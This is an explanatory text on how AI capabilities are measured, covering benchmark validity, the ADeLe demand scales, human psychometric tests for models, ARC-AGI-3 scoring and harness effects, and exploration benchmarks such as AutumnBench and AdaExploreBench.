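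In an analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared format contributed more to the agreement between two benchmarks than a shared concept did. The estimated coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks that use a language model as judge and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept no longer helped explain the agreement. A good score on multiple-choice questions may therefore carry over better to other multiple-choice questions than to written answers on the same subject.

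Some benchmarks also seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. In one question from BBQ, a popular test of social bias, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell from the passage. A model that picks John could be biased or just bad at noticing that information is missing. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A developer that cites this score as evidence of fairness may mainly be showing that its model reasons well.

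### Describing a task by its demands

A buyer could look at what the new task requires instead of relying on labels or on how other models performed. Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates these requirements on the 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive demands, including attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. The time scale is included because developers often make a question harder by adding more of the same work. Someone who gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time, although no single addition is harder.

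Each scale has a written guide that describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three sample questions for each level. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on joint ratings. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the joint ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

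One of their examples is a puzzle about five groups. Every A is a B, every D is an E, some of the Bs are also Cs, and no C is a D. The model must work out how A relates to E. (Nothing follows.) Zhou and colleagues suggest a level of 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. To see how such a rating leads to a prediction, suppose that success depends only on the most demanding scale and follows the curve

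$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a - d)}}$$

where a is the model's ability on that scale, d the demand of the question, and k how steeply success falls as demand rises. With k at 1.5, a model with a logical ability of 3.2 has a 23% chance of solving the puzzle, and one with an ability of 4.6 has a 71% chance. If both fail, the explanation for the first is that the puzzle was beyond its level, while the second was unlucky or had a weakness elsewhere.

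To estimate a model's ability on a scale, Zhou and colleagues group questions by level, leave out those that demand more on any other scale, and fit a curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the natural science curve was based on 3,785 questions and crossed 50% at 4.3. The model averaged 62% on these questions. If the test had included 500 copies of each level-5 question, the average would have dropped below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3. Repeating this for every scale gives the model's *ability profile*. Unlike a factor score or the Epoch index, the profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

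Zhou and colleagues therefore describe ability as independent of the task distribution. This is true when an examiner adds copies of the same questions, but not necessarily when the examiner replaces them with different ones. If one set of level-5 chemistry questions is harder than another in ways the guide doesn't capture, the model's estimated ability will depend on which set the examiner used.

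### How well the demands predict success

To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues replace the simple curve with an *assessor*, a statistical model trained on one language model's past successes and failures. Its inputs are a question's 18 demand levels and the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options. The assessor can then estimate the language model's chance of success on a question it has never attempted.

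The ADeLe Team reports AUC values for 15 models in two experiments. The assessor predicted the models' performance on new questions, which came from tasks it had seen in training in one experiment and from tasks it had never seen in the other.

| Model | New questions, familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.811 | 0.795 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
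| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |

Given one question that GPT-4o gets right and one that it gets wrong, both from unfamiliar tasks, the assessor gives the first a higher chance of success about 85% of the time. Across the 15 models, the assessor's accuracy fell by only about 0.03 on average when the tasks were unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues found that methods that predict success directly from a question's text told successes from failures about as well as the assessor on familiar tasks, but clearly worse on new tasks and new benchmarks.

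This method suits an undecided use better than Zhu's test does, because it needs no model's results on the new task. A developer can test its model now, and a buyer who chooses a job a year later can rate sample questions from that job to predict how the model will perform. The buyer still has to supply those questions, so the target must be chosen before any prediction can be made.

The "unfamiliar" tasks were also fairly similar to the familiar ones. They came from the same collection of text benchmarks, with questions that have definite answers, and a firm's real work may differ from all of them. Nor is a high AUC enough to justify deploying a model, because AUC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. If an assessor predicts 90% success on easy questions and 80% on hard ones when the true rates are 60% and 50%, the order is right but both predictions are 30 percentage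 points too high. Zhou and colleagues report that their predicted probabilities were closer to the true rates than those of the other methods.

### When the scales leave something out

The method fails most clearly when a task requires an ability that none of the scales covers. Zhou and colleagues left out auditory processing, for example, because the first version covered only text. Suppose a garage wants a model to listen to an engine and tell a worn bearing from a loose belt. The 18 scales might show a moderate demand for applied knowledge and little else. A model that knows a lot about engines would look well suited to the job even if it could not tell the two sounds apart. The garage would discover the omission only when the model did worse than predicted.

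Other abilities are on the list but poorly measured. Most of the benchmarks require neither understanding other minds nor spatial reasoning. In the published curves, only 343 questions support each model's estimate for understanding other minds, compared with 7,023 for applied science. A firm that wants a model to negotiate or calm angry customers would be relying on the least well-supported part of the profile. Several demands also rise together across the questions. Learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two other scales, which makes it hard to tell which ability a failure reflects.

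Very strong models are also hard to measure. If a model solves more than half of the questions at level 5, its curve crosses 50% beyond the range that the battery covers well, and its ability score becomes a guess about how it would do on questions that few people have written. The 15 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. GPT-4o and human raters may not be able to judge reliably the level of questions they can't solve themselves.

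As the title of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) suggests, a profile of abilities also leaves out propensities, or what a model tends to do when it could do several things. For example, a model may be able to check its sources but usually doesn't.

An examiner can find some of these gaps by testing the assessor's predictions on a small sample of the new task. If the model fails far more often than predicted, the task probably demands something that the scales omit or measure badly. This check needs some results from the new task, but far fewer than training a new predictor would.

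### Should AI models take human tests?

ADeLe takes many of its categories from human psychology, and other researchers give models the human tests themselves. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop giving models these tests. They compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean what it means for a person.

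Their argument is that a psychological test is more than a list of questions. Psychologists choose the questions and set the scoring by studying how a particular population answers, and a language model doesn't belong to that population. For scores to have the same meaning in two groups, the test needs *measurement invariance*, which requires that

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where X is the answer to a question, ξ the person's level on the trait, g the group, and F the distribution of answers. People and models with the same level of the trait should answer in the same way. If they do not, the test works differently in the two groups or the trait itself is different.

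A model can get average scores similar to people's on a personality questionnaire without responding to the content of any question. These questionnaires often use a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse some of the questions, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and with "I am quiet" count in opposite directions. If half the questions are reversed, a model that answers 5 to everything gets an average of 3. In one reference sample, human averages on five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would appear to have an ordinary human personality.

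Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence that ability tests also work differently for AI models than for people. They adapted Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern, to use strings of characters instead of pictures. Nine people solved about 44% of the text puzzles, compared with 81% for people who took a picture version in an earlier study. The AI models tended to do better on text than on pictures. In a memory test that involves searching boxes for tokens, people improved when they could see a record of their moves, which suggests that forgetting had held them back. The models always had this record, but some still failed the picture versions because they didn't use it correctly. A low score can therefore have a different cause in a model than in a person.

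Another, more practical objection is that developers can write ready-made solutions to a human test into a program, as Sanghi and Dowe did. Chollet raised this objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, but it did not lead him to reject psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. He wanted to use its lessons about test design to build new tests for AI that leave out crystallised abilities.

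Sühr and colleagues also want tests designed for AI, but much of the dispute can be resolved by separating two uses of a score. A researcher who claims that a model is as intelligent as the average adult because it scored 100 on an IQ test needs measurement invariance, and rarely has evidence of it. A buyer who wants to predict how a model will do at some job needs evidence from other models that the score predicts performance in similar work, even if the score doesn't mean what it would for a person. Human tests and AI-specific tests could each pass or fail this check. Across ten models, Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between their three adapted human tests combined and the average of eleven standard benchmarks. The picture version of Raven's matrices alone correlated only 0.09 with that average, though with so few models even a true correlation of 0.6 could produce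 such a result.

The same reasoning applies to scales based on human categories. The ADeLe Team considers the initial choice of categories relatively unimportant, as long as researchers then check how well the scales predict each model's successes and failures. On this view, a "logical reasoning" scale is worth keeping if it improves predictions, whether or not a model reasons as a person does.

Comparisons between two AI models need measurement invariance too. A model trained on the test questions will score higher than an equally able model that wasn't. Even without such leaks, the mix of questions can mislead a buyer. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right scores 84% on the two subjects combined, while a model that gets 80%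 right in both scores 80%. A chemical company that ranked them by combined score would choose the model that is worse at chemistry.

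## How are agents tested when the goal is withheld from them?

To test whether an AI agent can work out for itself what to do, an examiner has to leave out the instructions. She can set a goal and never state it, as psychologists do in the Wisconsin card test. ARC-AGI-3 applies this design to AI agents. Or she can let the agent explore before she announces the goal, which tests whether it learned things that help with goals it couldn't foresee.

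### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and revised the accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in April. On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing on the grid moves while the agent is thinking. A level ends when the agent meets the win condition, and reaching the next level is the only sign of success it gets.

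*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how the preview version of ls20, one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, gets harder over its levels without telling the player the goal or the rules. On the first level, the player has to find an object that changes the shape of a key, so that the key opens the exit. The second level adds pellets that give the player more steps. On the third, the key also needs the right colour, and on the eighth the player sees only part of the map.

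The designers allowed only knowledge they expect everyone to have, for example that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Chollet had proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and a system that already knows the game has few new skills to learn from it.

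Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. To check this, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if two games each needed a 300-line solution but a single program of 300 lines or fewer could solve both, they would probably be too similar. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the check uses program length, but only for programs that people can write. It can miss a similarity if nobody thinks of the short program.

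The designers also tested the games with random play and required that it succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts at a level. They allowed a higher success rate on opening levels, which serve as tutorials. On the first level of ls20, random play succeeds once in 355 attempts.

### People as the yardstick

Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

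486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they solved. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, which makes sense for a measure of ability. But the $5 bonus didn't depend on how many actions people took, so the results don't show how few actions they would need if they tried to minimize them.

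The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models through their developers' servers, and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. Official scores exclude the public games because a developer can prepare for them. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves.

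### How a level becomes a score

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline:

$$S_l = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)\right]^2$$

where hₗ is the baseline for level l and aₗ the number of actions the agent took. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, such as the third-best of five. People who got stuck do not count, so it describes a typical successful player and not a typical player.

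If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the agent scores 25%. Without squaring, it would score 50%, which the foundation considers too generous for such an inefficient solution. An agent that needs 100 actions would score 1%, but in official runs the foundation saves money by stopping agents at five times the human baseline, so any level an agent completes earns at least 4%.

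Later levels count for more. The score for a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all games. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5 and add up to 15. An agent that matches the baseline on three levels and fails the fourth gets 6/15, or 40%. The left-hand term stops it from getting more than 40% by being unusually quick on those three levels.

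The paper gives the highest possible score for one level as 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives about 132%. The difference affects how much an agent can make up for a slow level. Suppose an agent reaches the cap on each of the first four of five levels. With the formula as written, it can take up to 1.68 times the human number of actions on the last level and still score 100% for the game. If the cap were 115%, it could take only 1.20 times as many. In either case, an agent can get a perfect score without matching people on every level.

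The score also counts only actions, not how long a model reasons between moves or what that reasoning costs. The best run by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, cost about $19,000 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 per game. The human testers cost roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Winning without working out the goal

The foundation penalises extra actions because an agent can reach a hidden goal by accident. Rudakov and colleagues showed this on six preview games from 2025, using a program that learns nothing about a game's goal. The program divides the picture into single-coloured shapes and keeps a map of every state it has visited. It tries untested actions, starting with those on the shapes most likely to be buttons. When it has tried every promising action in one state, it takes the shortest known route to a state with untested actions.

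In eight-hour runs, this program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. A shorter comparison used the three private preview games and allowed up to 4,000 actions per game. An agent based on the language model GPT-4.1 completed five levels and an agent that chose actions at random completed six, so ranking them by completed levels alone would put the random agent first.

Under the 2026 rules, such a search scores almost nothing. If people need 50 actions for a level and the search needs 2,000, it scores 0.06%, and an official run would have stopped it after 250 actions. But the squared ratio also penalises careful exploration. An agent that spends 20 extra actions checking how an object behaves may understand the game better than one that guesses correctly, but score lower.

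According to OpenAI, models are not told how the benchmark scores them. An agent that wants to win therefore has no particular reason to use fewer actions. The scoring rule is different from the goal of winning, and both are at least partly hidden from the agent.

### A hidden goal, not a missing one

The official ARC-AGI-3 prompt for AI models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent knows that it can win but not what winning consists of. The designers fixed the win condition of every level in advance. This makes ARC-AGI-3 closer to the card test than to a keyboard in an empty room, but its feedback is much sparser than the card test's. An agent may take dozens of actions before it gets any sign that it was on the right track.

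*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" as one of the four abilities the benchmark tests, along with exploration, modelling and planning. It describes goal-setting as choosing what to aim for from the agent's "own intrinsic drive" and cues in the environment. But agents earn points for inferring somebody else's goal. An agent whose drive led it to arrange the coloured blocks symmetrically would score nothing unless symmetry happened to be the win condition. ARC Prize's later description, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, fits the games better because it refers to identifying target states "with only sparse rewards" and calls the goals closed-ended.

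Dividing a game into levels helps an examiner interpret a failure. The levels build on one another, so an agent that completes three and gets stuck on the fourth has probably understood the goal. But an agent that never completes the first level scores zero whether it missed the goal or found the goal and planned badly.

Withholding a goal also works only if the test-taker hasn't met it before. The foundation believes that developers' models had become familiar with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended this. Those benchmarks consist of coloured grids that a model receives as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which was the correct code, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones partly for this reason. If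 a developer trained a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, a high score would reflect both practice at such games and the ability to discover unfamiliar goals, and the score alone couldn't separate the two.

### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

When the benchmark was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. The best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. Within six months, scores had risen so far that the benchmark no longer separated people from the strongest AI models.

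| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a gain of 0.1 percentage points over 99.9% or 37.3 points over 62.7%, depending on the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools.

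With the Provider Adapter and the most reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected AI models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to complete the games. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the state of each game and for its plans, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening a part of colour 8 to three cells. ARC Prize concludes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

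The April paper claims that AI reasoning remains tied to what a model knows about a domain. These results make that claim outdated, at least for games of this kind. They are weaker evidence about goals outside such games, because every game has fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

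### Whose ability does the score measure?

Astra's two September scores come from the same model and the same set of games. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and uses "compaction", which condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

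| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also criticises comparisons between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because they mix the two harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

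OpenAI had explained the effect of memory two months earlier. When GPT-5.6 Sol played in the official harness, it lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history held at most 42 grids. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra.

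With the Standard harness, a model has to understand the game and write notes that will still make sense after it has lost the reasoning behind them. Human testers could remember their reasoning, so the adapter is closer to their conditions in this respect. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it and that a shared interface makes comparisons between developers fair. But the interface suits some models better than others, since a model trained to rely on retained reasoning will see a larger drop in score than one trained to take notes.

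The adapter result is more useful to a firm that plans to use Astra with these memory features, since that is the system it will get. A researcher who wants to compare models without their makers' software has more use for the Standard result. Neither result measures Astra alone, because a model can't play without some software to show it the grid and pass on its moves. The same issue came up for people with the notebook in the museum example.

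A harness can also contain knowledge of the test. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that lets a model write code to search its own history. In BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the Duke harness.

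The TR87 result shows that the model could read the grid and choose sensible moves, so its earlier score of zero had another cause. But part of the success belongs to the people at Duke, who had worked out what kind of help a model needs in such games. Their help did not work in BP35. The foundation concludes that scores with specially built harnesses measure the human intelligence that went into the harnesses. Two games and one model are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, although the foundation reports the same split across the wider set. The conclusion also applies less to Astra's adapter, because OpenAI developed retained reasoning and compaction for its ordinary products, and the 99.9% comes from games that the public had not seen.

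Other developers have reported similar jumps. Strands Agents says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its open-source harness, compared with an official 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier jump on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, where a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

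### Exploring first and learning the goal later

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent looks for the goal while it explores. In MicroDYN, a psychological test that Samuel Greiff, Sascha Wüstenberg and Joachim Funke presented in 2012, the test-taker learns the goal only after exploring. She first spends a few minutes changing the inputs of a small simulated system and watching what happens to its outputs, and draws a diagram of what affects what. The examiner then gives her target values for the outputs, which she has to reach in a few steps.

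For example, suppose a simulated plant has two inputs, fertilisers A and B, and two outputs, height and number of leaves. On each step,

$$\text{height}_{t+1} = \text{height}_t + 2A, \qquad \text{leaves}_{t+1} = \text{leaves}_t + A - B$$

The person doesn't see these equations. She can work out all the effects by changing A alone and then B alone, but if she changes both fertilisers at once, she can't tell which one caused what. The examiner then asks her to raise the height from 10 to 18 and keep the leaves at 10. She needs 4 units of A for the height and 4 units of B to cancel A's effect on the leaves. Someone who noticed only that A makes the plant taller will reach the right height but end up with 14 leaves.

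The examiner could have asked for many other combinations of height and leaves, and a person who knows the equations could have worked out how to reach any that are possible. The design is therefore attractive when nobody has decided how a score will be used, because a person who explores well is prepared for goals that haven't been named yet. But all the goals are target values for outputs that the test-taker could see from the beginning, and she never has to decide whether height matters more than leaves.

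Dietrich Dörner and Funke, who had helped to develop MicroDYN, objected in 2017 that tests like it leave out much of what made complex problems interesting to psychologists. Dörner's best-known earlier study, published in 1983, put students in charge of Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables. Each student governed it for ten simulated years, with the general instruction to look after its well-being. The students had to decide what well-being meant and which problems came first. Goals could also conflict, since money spent on housing could not go to the town's watch factory.

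The objection is sound as a point about construct validity. A high MicroDYN score is evidence that someone can discover how a small system works and steer it to a stated target, but not that they can choose sensible targets for a town. The older design, however, requires researchers to decide what a good mayor would have achieved. If one student leaves the town richer and another leaves it with better housing, their ranking depends on how the researchers weigh money against homes. A long simulation also yields only one town per person, while a series of short MicroDYN systems lets an examiner check whether someone explores well in general or was lucky once.

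### Preparing for every goal

In 2020, Chi Jin and colleagues worked out mathematically how much exploration an agent needs if the goal could be anything. In their setup, called *reward-free exploration*, the agent first explores an environment without rewards. It then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy for it using only the data it has already recorded.

Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, an agent can prepare itself for every possible reward function at once. For each of them, it will find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the number of practice runs it needs is of the order of

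$$\frac{S^2 A \cdot \text{poly}(H)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where S is the number of states the environment can be in, A the number of available actions, H the number of steps in each run, and poly(H) a fixed polynomial in H. Doubling the number of states quadruples the practice, and so does halving the permitted error. They also proved that no method can avoid growth with S²A/ε² in the worst case.

The method works because every goal in the environment depends on the same facts about where actions lead. The agent practises reaching each state in turn and records what happens when it tries different actions there. It can ignore states that it almost never reaches, because no policy could collect much reward in them. Once it has a good enough record of the rest, it can find a policy for a new goal by planning.

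An agent needs more practice when it doesn't know the goal in advance. The required practice grows roughly in proportion to S², where S is the number of states, compared with S for a single known goal. Doubling the number of states therefore requires about four times as much practice instead of twice as much. But the guarantee for unknown goals doesn't depend on which goals are likely, so nobody has to choose weights for them.

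"Every goal" covers only goals within one environment whose rewards depend on states and actions the agent can tell apart. If the agent's record of a kitchen leaves out temperature, it isn't prepared for the goal of keeping the soup warm. The bound is also useless for large environments unless the agent can generalise from one state to another. A grid with 4,096 cells and 16 colours has 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible pictures. Any one game uses only a tiny fraction of them, but that is often still too many to visit one by one.

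### Questions about a whole environment

Warrier and colleagues turned this idea into a test called AutumnBench. An agent or a person first explores a small grid world without any reward. The examiner then sets three kinds of task that someone who understood the world could do: fill in a hidden part of a scene, plan a way to reach a given state, and notice when the rules have changed. The benchmark has 43 worlds with three tasks each, for a total of 129 tasks.

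The questions are about the world rather than a particular path through it, so a test-taker can't do well just by repeating moves that worked before. Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with leading language models, and the people did better. The models were from 2025, well before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer ones. The examiner still chooses the questions, so a test-taker gets no credit for learning a great deal about something no question covers.

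Other benchmarks described as testing exploration withhold less. *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents tasks in Minecraft and states the final goal, but leaves out some of the necessary steps. An instruction might name a block to mine without mentioning that the agent first needs the right tool. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 78% of tasks with a single step, but only 24% of those with hidden steps. It knew the goal throughout, so the drop is evidence about planning rather than about finding goals. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail even when every step is obvious.

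### Finding a rule that changes

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 256 cases from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. Each case states the task but hides the rule that determines which answers are good. For example, an agent might have to review card payments and choose one of four responses, from doing nothing to blocking the card. The hidden rule might be that large payments from new accounts call for the strongest response.

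Before each batch of payments, the agent can invent test cases and see how much each response would be worth. It decides which cases to try and when to stop. It knows that the rule belongs to one of four families. In one family, for example, the rule adds up evidence from several factors. In another, all the conditions must be met before a strong response is right. The agent doesn't know which family applies or which factors matter.

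At some point the rule changes without warning. One factor stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to have the opposite effect. In the payments example, failed passwords might replace account age as a factor, and small payments might become more suspicious than large ones because thieves have begun to test stolen cards with small amounts. The agent can discover the change by noticing that its results have worsened or by repeating old test cases.

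Wang and colleagues measured success by "calibrated accuracy", which gives partial credit for nearly correct choices. Random choices score 0% on average, and perfect choices score 100%. None of the eight models reached 70%.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different cases tried | Score for identifying what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
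| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3% |

The model that tried the most cases did not perform best. When Wang and colleagues forced models to try more cases, average accuracy fell by 2.0 points. It rose by 9.4 points when models could keep a record of payments they had already dealt with, which the normal test removes. Wang and colleagues infer that the models can learn a rule from good evidence but are poor at choosing cases that provide it. This is plausible, although they did not directly measure how good the chosen cases were. Old payments may also be especially useful evidence because they come from the same source as the payments still to be scored.

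This benchmark tests an assumption behind reward-free exploration, that the environment stays the same after the agent has explored it. The six models that had learned something useful before the environment changed lost an average of 27 points of accuracy in the first batch afterward. By the end, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. The benchmark doesn't show whether an agent can prepare for an unknown goal, because the agent knows from the start that it will be reviewing payments.

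Average accuracy over the whole test was 6.2 points higher without the change. In 36% of the cases that Wang and colleagues could compare, a model described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change. Models were better at spotting a new factor than at noticing that a familiar one now worked in the opposite direction. For example, a model reviewing payments might learn to look for failed passwords but still let the small test payments through.

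## Can an agent that chooses its own goals be scored?

The designers of those tests fixed every right answer before the agent began. An agent that chooses its own goals has no right answers to find, but two such agents can still differ in ways that seem to matter. One might map an island and learn to build bridges while the other keeps walking into the same wall. Researchers have tried to measure this difference without setting a task, but an agent can raise its score on most of these measures without becoming more able.

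### Counting different states

One approach is to measure how many different situations an agent gets into. A common measure is *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

where p(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. An agent that divides its time equally between four rooms scores 2 bits, and one that never leaves the first room scores 0. Entropy rewards getting around and not lingering anywhere.

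Scoring an agent by the entropy of the states it visits rewards noise. Suppose one room has a television that shows 1,024 patterns of static equally often, and each pattern counts as a separate state. An agent that sits and watches scores 10 bits. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) mentions this kind of fixation as a known problem with agents trained to seek novelty. An examiner can leave the screen out of her description of the states, but then she has decided which differences matter. She faces the same decision if she counts activities instead. Ten towers of different shapes count as one activity if her list has a single entry for building, and as ten if it has an entry for each shape.

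### Control over what happens next

*Empowerment*, a measure from 2005, captures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. For a single step from state s, it is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

where A is the action and S′ the next state. I is the mutual information between them, or how many bits the action reveals about what comes next. The maximum means that the calculation uses whichever mix of actions gives the highest value. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach.

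For example, an agent in a room of three squares by three can stay put or try to move up, down, left or right. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Position | Squares it can be on next | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |

If the floor is so slippery that every action sends the agent to a random square, its empowerment is 0 everywhere, although its entropy is as high as possible. Watching static also gives the agent no empowerment, because its actions don't change the picture. But an agent with 64 buttons that each light a different lamp has an empowerment of 6 bits, even if the lamps are useless. Like the POWER of a chess position, empowerment in this form describes the state an agent is in rather than the agent itself.

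*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) makes the score depend on the agent by averaging empowerment over the states that the agent actually encounters. An agent that gets itself into positions with many options then scores higher. The paper links this "effective empowerment" to higher expected reward on tasks, but only if rewards are uniformly distributed. This resembles the assumption behind the no free lunch theorems, that every goal counts equally. Another difficulty arises if the calculation uses the actions that the agent itself selects. An expert who always makes the same good move in the same situation would score 0, because her move adds no information beyond the situation itself, while a player who dithers between several moves would score higher.

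Neither empowerment nor the entropy of what an agent sees is a dependable substitute for success at a task. In five sets of results in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), the correlation with the reward agents earned ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 for empowerment and from 0.19 to 0.98 for entropy.

### People with no stated objective

Lidayan and colleagues compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft. The 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older watched a video explaining the buttons, then played for up to 20 minutes. They had no stated objective and saw no score. One type of agent acted at random. Two others learned from rewards for novelty or variety, and a fourth learned from rewards for staying alive and for reaching the game's "achievements", such as making a tool.

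| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean achievement | Share of achievements reached in an average game |
| Map coverage | Share of the map visited in an average game |
| Overall achievement | Share of achievements reached at least once |
| Breadth | How completely the player worked through the easier achievements before the harder ones |
| Depth | How advanced the player's most advanced achievement was |

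Lidayan and colleagues chose these five scores, and four of them depend on a list of achievements adapted from the game's own list. The players didn't know the scores or the adapted list.

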